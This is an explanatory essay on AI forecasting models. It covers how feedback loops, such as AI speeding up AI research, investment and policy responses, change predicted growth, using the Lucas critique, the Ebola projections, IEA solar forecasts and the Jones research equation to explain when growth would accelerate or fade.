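# Omitted feedback loops and endogenous responses in AI forecasting models

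## What a forecasting model takes as given and what it lets respond

A forecasting model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of equations that uses assumptions about computing power, research and money to predict, for example, the year in which AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, or the pace at which they improve until then. Modellers must choose which quantities follow a schedule set in advance and which respond to what AI can do. They often put research speed, investment and government policy on a schedule, but each of these may change as AI improves. Letting even one respond can turn a smooth curve of AI progress into an explosive or a stalled one.

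Economists call a quantity *exogenous* when the modeller sets it outside the model, and *endogenous* when the model's own equations determine it, so that it responds to the model's other quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, doubles when the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves. A simple forecast might assume that efficiency doubles every year, reaching 32 times its starting level after five years. Efficiency is exogenous in this forecast, so its value in year four is the same whether the AI of year three can barely write a test script or can run a research laboratory. To make efficiency endogenous, the modeller would treat its growth as the product of research, give AI a share of that research, and let the share rise with capability.

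A yearly doubling is a round number for illustration. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It may also be a mistake to tie efficiency to the calendar. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it accounts for, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much computing a developer uses. If that is right, a fixed yearly schedule becomes inaccurate as soon as growth in computing slows, even if AI never does any research.

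Once efficiency depends on AI and AI depends on efficiency, the model contains a *feedback loop*, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. Better AI speeds up research, faster research raises efficiency, and higher efficiency improves AI. This is a reinforcing loop because it amplifies any change. A balancing loop dampens change, as when better AI leads developers to order more chips, the orders raise chip prices, and the higher prices limit further orders.

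Forecasters have studied research speed more than any other response. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates a trend in AI capability, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists what a simple extrapolation by calendar date leaves out. Automated AI research could accelerate the trend, while limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow it by slowing growth in computing and staff.

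Chips and investment can respond too. *Announcing GATE*, from the research institute Epoch AI, presents an economic model in which automation raises economic growth and part of the proceeds goes back into AI development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the same equations also describe a single AI company whose revenue pays for its next chips, and they regard that loop as plainly at work already.

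Policy is the response that modellers most often leave out. It can create a balancing feedback, as when a government alarmed by capable AI restricts it, or a reinforcing one, as when a government afraid of falling behind subsidises it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, gives probabilities of acceleration that leave out any human action to slow AI, and says that the likelihood with everything considered is lower.

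Most working models take some quantities as given and let others respond. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, is a compact example. It takes human labour and computing as given. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year, while computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model calculates software efficiency and the automated share of AI research from its equations. So if AI takes over research sooner than expected in this model, software improves faster, but developers don't buy more chips in response. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes a similar division but holds computing constant.

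Modelers have decent reasons to hold some quantities to a fixed schedule. Each response they add needs an equation, with parameters that may never have been measured. METR's model has 8 parameters against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its author built it partly because the larger model's predicted dates varied so much with one poorly known parameter. A fixed schedule does harm when the quantity would have departed from it by enough, and soon enough, to change the predicted date.

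### Effective compute, time horizon and elasticity

*Effective compute* is the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a modeller can treat a better algorithm as if it were a larger computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year, and would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 if that continued. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles each year, effective compute grows 10-fold a year.

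Effective compute measures the inputs to an AI system. To measure output, many forecasters use the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their example an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on November 20, 2026. Citing that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

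An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output that a 1 percent change in an input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 percent more computing for experiments raises the pace of discovery by 0.4 percent, the elasticity of that pace with respect to computing is 0.4. For a power function such as Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a at every point on the curve.

### One equation, three exponents

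Much of the argument about feedback in AI forecasts comes down to one elasticity. Let A be the level of algorithmic efficiency, or of whatever else the modeller tracks, and let its speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the pace at the start, and p, the growth exponent, is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the level, A. It combines how much harder research gets with how much AI adds to the research effort. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 1.41 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by 2.83 if p is 1.5.

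Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Each version then begins at the same speed, one that would double A in a year if the percentage rate stayed where it was. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

and so the three solutions are

- for p = 0.5, A(t) = (1 + kt/2)²
- for p = 1, A(t) = e^(kt) = 2^t
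- for p = 1.5, A(t) = 1/(1 − kt/2)²

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 4.00 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.48 | 5.66 | 56 |
| 2.885 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p = 1.5, the denominator reaches zero when kt/2 = 1, after about 2.9 years. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before (0.85 years, then 0.60, then 0.42), so infinitely many doublings fit into 2.9 years. With p = 0.5, the doublings take longer each time, at 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 years.

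A *finite-time singularity* is a point in time at which a model's curve goes to infinity. The model must fail before then, because some limit or delay that the equation omits will take over. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through equations of this kind and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Such a model can still be a good one for the period before the limits take effect.

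*Explosive growth*, also called super-exponential growth, is the broader term for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. In the equation above, any p above 1 produces both explosive growth and a singularity, but that is peculiar to the power law. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be explosive, but the quantity would be finite on every date.

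### Why early data barely separate the curves

After one year, the highest of the three curves is 29 percent above the lowest. Less than two years later, one curve is at 4 and another is undefined. To tell the curves apart in time, a forecaster therefore needs measurements with an error well below 29 percent and must also know the starting pace.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate k from the same data as p, which makes the problem worse. With k set to 0.83 for p = 0.5 and to 0.59 for p = 1.5, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. Halfway through the year, the p = 0.5 and p = 1.5 curves differ from the exponential by only about 3 percent. The p = 1.5 curve still goes to infinity after 3.4 years.

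Real measurements are much rougher than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the leading time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval corresponds to a 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold increase over a year.

Balancing loops are just as hard to detect in early data. Ord writes the standard case as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where the subtracted term dampens growth and K is the ceiling. With K = 100 and the same starting pace as before, A reaches 1.98 after a year, against 2.00 without a ceiling. The difference is only 1 percent, even though the first curve will level off at 100 and the second will grow without limit.

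A dispute over METR's chart shows the problem with real data. METR fits an exponential, and found in March 2025 that it matched the horizons far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape that a p above 1 produces. It also warns against fitting an S-curve to data from the early part of a rise, where small differences can produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to models released up to November 2025. The curve passed its steepest point on June 6, 2025, and followed the data more closely than the exponential did, although the two fits are hard to compare because they minimise different errors. The paper presents the S-curve as a plausible alternative to METR's reading and argues that data alone cannot rule out either.

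A year of further data counts against that S-curve. This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be below five hours, which is far below horizons of a working week.

Whether the growth is exponential or faster remains open. The doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023, and about 110 days in the November 2026 report, which uses a larger set of tasks. Either a steadily rising growth rate or a single increase in the growth rate in 2024, when developers began training models to reason, would produce this sequence.

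The scale adds some doubt. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Ord notes more generally that the same progress can be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. He concludes that without assuming a power law, returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. They are still evidence, but limited. Most of the difference between two long-range forecasts therefore has to come from their assumptions about causes.

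### A loop without an explosion

All three curves in the example contain a reinforcing feedback loop, since A appears in the equation for its own growth. Without the loop (p = 0), A would rise in a straight line and reach 3 after 2.9 years. At p = 0.5, A reaches 4 in the same time, but its percentage growth rate still falls throughout.

Forethought makes the same point with a simple example economy. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the inputs. Inputs then grow by 1 percent. When inputs have doubled to 400, output must also have doubled, to 40, for growth to stay at 1 percent. If output is 80, growth speeds up to 2 percent; if it is 30, growth slows to 0.75 percent. Output feeds back into input in all three cases, and whether growth speeds up or slows depends on how much output rises as inputs increase.

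Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of longer loops by multiplying the elasticities along each chain, then adding up the separate loops. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.6 percent, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.5 percent. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.3. Suppose also that past discoveries help researchers directly, with an elasticity of 0.4. The total, which corresponds to p, is 0.7, so growth slows in percentage terms even though AI is speeding up its own development. For the growth rate to rise, the loop through AI would need a strength above 0.6, as it would have if both of its elasticities were 0.8.

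## The Lucas critique, and what omitted responses did to forecasts in other fields

Multiplying elasticities around a loop gives a reliable answer only while the elasticities stay the same, and macroeconomists have argued for fifty years about whether theirs do. Robert Lucas started the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), with an objection now called the Lucas critique. At the time, governments compared policies using large statistical models. Economists estimated how people had responded to taxes, prices and incomes in the past, then used those estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that people had chosen those responses to suit the old policy and would choose differently under a new one, so relationships that the models treated as fixed would change.

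One of Lucas's examples, a tax credit for companies that buy equipment, shows how large the error can be. The standard estimates of its effect assumed that companies would treat any credit as permanent. But governments used the credit as a temporary measure to fight recessions, and companies that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy equipment before it does. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one would raise it about 4.5 times as much. He expected a model with realistic delays to lower these figures somewhat.

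### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when prices are rising quickly. The leading models of the 1970s implied that a government could use it to get permanently higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model economy in which the curve appears in the data, but permanently higher inflation does not permanently raise output.

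Sellers in this economy work in many separate markets. Each knows the current price of its own good but not the general price level. If the price has risen because customers want more of that good, the seller should produce more. If all prices are rising together, it should not. The seller has to guess, using past experience. Let τ² be the variance of prices in single markets relative to the general level, and σ² the variance of the general level around what people expected. The best guess attributes to the seller's own market a fraction

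θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of any surprise in the price. If β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they believe is their own, then across all markets

output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For example, suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so that θ is 0.5. Inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, and everyone expects 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend, and in a year with no inflation, it is 1 percent below. An economist who plots these years finds a straight line, on which output's percentage deviation from trend is one percentage point less than half the inflation rate.

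Now the government decides to hold inflation at 6 percent. The line predicts that output will stay 2 percent above trend permanently. That is correct only while sellers expect 2 percent inflation. Once they expect 6 percent, the constant in the economist's equation moves from −1 to −3 and output returns to trend. The slope can change too. If the new policy makes the general price level more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. More years of data from the old policy would not have revealed either change.

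Lucas then states the point for any model. Let y be the state of the economy, x the policy instruments, and ε and η random shocks. From here on, θ stands for all the parameters that describe behaviour, and λ for the parameters that describe policy:

x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

In the Phillips example, λ contains average inflation and σ², and the formula for the sellers' fraction is one part of θ(λ). A change of policy affects the economy directly through x and indirectly by changing θ. The conventional models captured only the direct effect because they used a fixed θ instead of θ(λ). Lucas thought economists could estimate θ(λ) for policies that people know and understand, but not for a series of surprises. Bormetti and Corsi (2022), in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, attempt something close to such an estimate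 with a model of US inflation, output and interest rates whose coefficients change in response to past shocks.

Lucas accepted that the conventional models forecast well over a few quarters. He thought this was because forecasters kept adjusting them, re-estimating the equations often and shifting the constant after a run of errors in one direction. These adjustments keep a model close to recent data, but they don't ensure that its forecasts will be accurate ten years ahead.

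### AI trends as reduced-form models

The economist's line through the inflation data is a *reduced-form model*, which extends an observed statistical pattern without representing its causes. A *structural model* represents the causes and decisions behind the pattern, as Lucas's account of the sellers does. Trends in AI capability are mostly reduced-form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on that scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper notes that this method does not account for what drives the trend.

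Suppose that time horizon rises with the square root of effective compute. At the growth rates used earlier, 5-fold a year for computing and 2-fold for algorithmic efficiency, the horizon grows about 3.2-fold a year. A forecaster who knows only the horizons fits that trend and predicts a 32-fold rise over three years. If investors lose patience and computing grows only 2-fold a year, the actual rise is 8-fold. If instead AI speeds up research and efficiency grows 8-fold a year, the rise is about 250-fold. The square-root relation holds in all three cases, but the forecast is wrong in the last two because it extrapolates from the date without accounting for changes in spending and research.

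This kind of trend line is therefore weaker than the Phillips curve, which at least included the policy variable, inflation. Adding computing and research effort would make the model comparable to those Lucas criticised, and his objection would then apply. For example, developers short of chips might use less computing for training and let their models reason for longer on each task, which could change the square root to some other power.

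*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that agreement among separate trends in computing, benchmark scores and time horizons should raise confidence. It should, but by less than agreement among three independent measurements would, because the same spending drives all three trends and a funding cut would slow them all at once.

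Forecasters who extrapolate can also treat the list of things AI can do as fixed. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticizes economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20 percent of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that 23 percent of it would be profitable to automate. Total costs would then fall by about 15 percent on the resulting 4.6 percent of work. Erdil finds this reasonable if the technology remains a better version of today's language models. But the 20 percent reflects what AI could do at one moment, and a decade of research would raise it. He still considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does passably.

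### Where the analogy fails

Lucas's argument depends on expectations. Output returns to trend because sellers have learned to expect inflation. AI can speed up AI research even if nobody expects it to. For example, if a model writes in an hour the experimental code that used to take a day, research moves faster.

Lucas's remedy was for economists to work out what well-informed people would decide under a known rule. Such reasoning cannot show how many better algorithms a laboratory will find when it doubles its research effort, so researchers have to measure this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* ranks better data on how efficiency responds to research effort as the most valuable step towards judging whether an intelligence explosion is plausible. Lucas treated technology separately, suggesting in a footnote that a random walk describes its effect on production well.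 A random walk is a series of unpredictable steps with no preferred direction, whereas a feedback loop from AI to research would have one.

The analogy is much closer for investment and regulation. A company orders chips and builds data centres years before they earn anything, so its spending depends on what it expects AI to be worth. A rule it expects next year can also change what it builds this year.

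### Does the past trend already contain the feedback?

AI has been affecting its own development for some time, because programmers at AI companies use AI tools and revenue from AI pays for chips. A defender of trend lines can therefore argue that the data already reflect these feedback loops, and that a forecaster who adds them to the trend counts them twice.

The objection is correct if the feedback loops keep a constant strength. An exponential curve with a growth exponent of 1 has a feedback loop in it from the start, and extrapolation predicts it perfectly. Extrapolation fails when the strength changes. Suppose human research effort is constant, and AI adds effort equal to 1 percent of it in the first year and doubles its contribution every year. By year five AI adds 16 percent, and total effort has grown by about 3.5 percent a year. Over the next five years total effort grows by 39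 percent a year. The trend from the first five years includes the feedback, but at less than a tenth of its later effect.

A second difficulty is that a trend shows only the combined effect of the forces behind it. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) uses a model in which next period's inflation, measured from its long-run level, is A times this period's plus B times the interest rate. The central bank sets the interest rate at F times inflation, so each disturbance is multiplied by A + BF every period. If A is 1.2 and BF is −0.4, disturbances shrink by a fifth each period and the economy appears stable. If the bank stops reacting, they grow by a fifth each period, which past inflation data alone would not have revealed. A steady AI trend could likewise combine growing help from AI with the growing difficulty of research, and it would stay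 steady only if the two continued to offset each other.

Chatelain and Ralf believe that economists can separate such parts with the right statistical methods, and that Lucas overstated the obstacle.

Trend lines in AI have nonetheless done better than many of their critics. When Ge and colleagues argued that time horizons might be following an S-curve, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that fitted the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*. A missing response is a reason to widen a forecast's range of outcomes, but to move the central prediction, a critic has to say which response is missing and roughly how strong it is.

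### Replies to Lucas

Economists kept using the models that Lucas criticized, and some of their reasons carry over to AI. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked how big a policy change must be before people revise their view of what the government is doing. In their model, the central bank switches at random between low money growth, which lasts 30 years on average, and high money growth, which lasts 10. People can't see which policy is in force, so they infer it from money growth. A small departure from the usual pattern barely changes their beliefs, so a model that assumes a fixed policy still forecasts well.

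Leeper and Zha call a change modest if its direct effect on the economy is within about two standard deviations of the usual variation. Many of the changes that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this definition, though some of them considerably affect output and prices. They also found that a small change that persists is more likely to make the forecast inaccurate than a large one that soon ends. People can dismiss one big surprise as an accident, but a long run of small surprises in the same direction suggests to them that the policy has changed.

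Recent work describes similar limits. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers projections of this kind most credible for moderate changes over short periods, and least credible for large, persistent, one-sided changes. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this problem when they calculated the best path for US interest rates from 2006. To follow that path, the central bank would have had to surprise the public by a large amount in several consecutive quarters, which Kitagawa and Martinalli concede is hard to believe.

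By this standard, an AI trend should hold despite a late chip delivery or one unusually large investment. It may not hold when AI helps with research, because that help pushes in the same direction every quarter. Forecasters can reasonably ignore this effect over the next six months, but not over the next six years.

Another reply is that the predicted instability rarely turned up. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique in them. Their own example, the demand for money in Britain, contradicted it. The usual test checks whether a relation keeps the same coefficients when the process behind its inputs changes. But Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried the test on a simulated economy and concluded that it cannot detect the problem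 Lucas described in small samples. AI forecasters have very small samples, and the time-horizon series begins only in 2019, so the lack of a clear break in it is weak evidence that no response is under way.

The third reply concerns the new structural models that economists built to meet Lucas's objection. Their parameters for tastes and technology were supposed to stay fixed whatever the government did. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, let those parameters vary and estimated them on 184 quarters of US data. The parameters for firms' reluctance to change their prices moved with inflation, and firms were less reluctant when inflation was high. Some of this movement may be spurious, because the model assumed that shocks to the economy were equally large in all periods. Estrella and Fuhrer, at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York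 and Boston, also found that some models with forward-looking people were less stable than simpler, purely backward-looking models.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who held that a parameter is structural only with respect to the changes someone has in mind. One example in AI forecasting models is the returns to software research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An estimate from years in which humans did the research may hold when a laboratory hires more researchers, but it may not hold when AI systems replace them, which is the change that long-range forecasts are about. A structural model of AI can therefore fail in the way Lucas described, although the assumption about which number has to hold is explicit.

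### Ebola: a response outside the scenario

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 8,000 Ebola cases by the end of the month and 550,000 by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2014). That growth would require cases to double every 18 days. KFF calculated in *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* that the corrected figure was 14 percent of the two countries' population.

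The World Health Organization eventually counted roughly 25,000 cases in the two countries over the whole epidemic. The comparable projection for January, which also excluded unreported cases, was 550,000, or 22 times the final count.

The CDC made this estimate conditional on no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved, so it was not a prediction. Martin Meltzer and colleagues, who built the model, describe it in *Estimating the future number of cases in the Ebola epidemic* (2014) as a tool for planning further disease control. They also modeled a stronger response. If about 70 percent of patients were in isolation by late December, with safe burials, the epidemic would be nearly over by the end of January, according to a summary in Charles River's *Sobering Ebola forecasts from the WHO, CDC*. The blog post *MMWR* (2014) reports that the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden,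 said at the time that the worst cases were unlikely and that the data were a month old.

So the model could represent the response only as a number that the user typed in. It had no *reaction rule*, an assumption about how governments or the public change their behaviour as the situation changes. A planner doesn't need such a rule to work out what would happen without more treatment beds, but does need one to forecast how many people will fall ill. An epidemic that doubles every 18 days is certain to provoke a reaction, and in this case the projection may have helped to provoke it.

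The final count can't be used to test the scenario, which assumed that treatment capacity would not grow and communities would not change their burial practices. Both changes happened. How fast the disease would have spread without them is unknown, and 550,000 may have been too high even under the scenario's assumptions. Forethought's probabilities that AI progress will accelerate are also conditional, since they leave out any human action to slow it, and readers can misuse them in the same way.

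### Solar power: a response inside the scenario

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections for each energy source in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The 2002 to 2010 editions projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. It added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's news outlet, Unearthed. The IEA's main scenario in 2018 still had yearly solar additions declining until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

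*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how the agency repeated its error. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. The forecasters Lucas described had done the same when they shifted the constant in an equation and left the rest unchanged.

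These projections were conditional too. The main scenario, now called Stated Policies, represents governments' existing commitments, according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). It leaves out subsidies that governments had not yet announced, which must account for some of the error. But it does allow costs to fall. Manufacturers learn as they produce, so more installations make panels cheaper, and cheaper panels lead to more installations. This reinforcing loop operates even when policy stays the same, and a forecast of flat yearly installations leaves almost no room for it.

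The loop can cause a large forecast error even without explosive growth. By a common rule of thumb, solar panels become about 20 percent cheaper each time the total ever produced doubles, so the elasticity of cost with respect to that total is −0.32. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in cost raises yearly installations by 2 percent. Yearly installations then rise with the total to the power 0.64. Because this exponent is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms. Yet by the time the total has risen 10-fold, yearly installations are 4.4 times as high as at the start, and a forecast that holds them constant is too low by that factor.

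Nobody has cleanly divided the IEA's error between falling costs, new subsidies and cheaper loans. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) notes that the agency revised its assumptions about financing costs in 2020, and that its forecast for 2021 was still nearly 40 percent higher than the one made a year earlier. A study of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, provides some evidence that the loop mattered. The agency's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand, which has no strong reinforcing loop, but far too low for solar power, whose cost falls with use.

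The errors were also all in the same direction. A model whose errors are only noise should miss in both directions, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the model omits a response. METR's estimates of the time horizon's doubling time have also become shorter each time. But three estimates from overlapping data, the latest on a different set of tasks, are much weaker evidence than two decades of energy outlooks.

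## AI that speeds up AI research: the equation and its threshold

Solar power forecasts neglected a feedback loop in manufacturing, but the loop that could most change long-range AI forecasts is in research. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If they come to do most of the research, the labour available for AI research will grow as AI improves. Forecasters now use a model of research and its results, which economists have had since the 1990s, to work out when such growth would speed up or fade.

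### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Charles Jones introduced the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain growth in the whole economy. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams may look for the same improvement, and for the extra time large organisations spend on coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.

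The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed staff, each doubling of efficiency lowers this growth rate by 29 percent if β is 0.5 and by 41 percent if β is 0.75. Growth would stay exponential only if β were zero.

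Ideas do seem to get harder to find in other fields. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cites computer chips, whose transistor counts doubled every two years, and American corn, whose yields doubled every 20 years. Both needed more and more research to sustain those rates. Economists dispute whether a constant percentage gain is the right measure of research progress. For AI it probably is, because doubling efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI systems on the same chips.

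### Human researchers on a fixed schedule

Suppose first that people do all the research and that L is exogenous, so companies hire at a pace that AI progress cannot change. The growth rate of efficiency stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.2. For efficiency to double every year, the research staff must then grow by 78 percent a year, which makes it 323 times its original size after ten years. If β is 0.75 instead, the staff must grow 2.4-fold a year, which makes it about 5,800 times its original size after ten years.

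No industry can hire like that for long. If hiring stops and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the one before. If the staff keeps growing by 10 percent a year, the growth rate of human labour in METR's model after 2029, efficiency growth gradually approaches 12 percent a year.

For most of history, better technology made it possible to feed more people, who then improved the technology further. According to Forethought, the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

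### AI as the research staff

AI could restore the link between technology and the number of researchers, and much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let C be the computing that runs them. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = CA

Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago, in models where AI labour speeds up progress in chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

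dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and replaces k in the earlier equation dA/dt = kA^p. The growth exponent p is then 1 + λ − β, so p is greater than 1, and growth speeds up, exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β.

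The condition λ > β is the same as λ/β > 1, where λ/β is the returns to software research, or the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. This ratio determines how much hiring a company needs to keep progress steady when its researchers are human, and whether progress accelerates without any hiring when they are AIs.

With λ = 0.6 again and β = 0.5, p is 1.1, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) = 0.93 times as long as the last. If efficiency starts at a pace that would double it in a year, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 1/((p − 1)k), or 14.4 years, at which point the model reaches a singularity. This total is proportional to the initial doubling time, so an initial doubling time of one month would give about 14 months.

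If β is 0.75, p is 0.85, and each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the last. The table compares these two cases with research by people.

| Who does the research | Years to 1 doubling | Years to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Years to 20 doublings (about 1 million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed number, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 89 | 2,950 |
| People, growing 78% a year, β = 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
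| AI on fixed computing, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| AI on fixed computing, β = 0.75 | 1.05 | 18 | 67 |

In the explosive case, growth accelerates slowly for years. Halfway to the singularity, efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold, but its growth rate has only doubled. Even in the fading case, AI researchers make progress much faster. With β at 0.75, they achieve ten doublings in 18 years, while a fixed number of people would need about 350 years.

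In both cases, AI systems become more numerous but never smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the returns. They point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve little. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise the returns. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case a model that measured progress by intelligence would show lower returns.

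They also doubt that the equation holds at such speeds. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. With λ at 0.6, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast from the first day, even though many experiments would still take weeks to run.

### Adding up the loops

The threshold is a special case of the rule from Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies the elasticities along each loop and then adds the results. In the Jones equation, efficiency affects its own growth through two loops. In the first, past discoveries change how hard the next ones are, with a strength of 1 − β. The second runs through AI labour, which rises one for one with efficiency and increases progress with an elasticity of λ, so its strength is 1 × λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, the same growth exponent as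 before, and growth accelerates by itself only if this total is above one.

The rule is most useful when a given percentage gain in efficiency doesn't produce the same percentage gain in labour. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how these two requirements can fall by different amounts. If an improvement halves a model's size with no loss of ability, running the model takes half as much computing. Training it takes a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs only half as much data.

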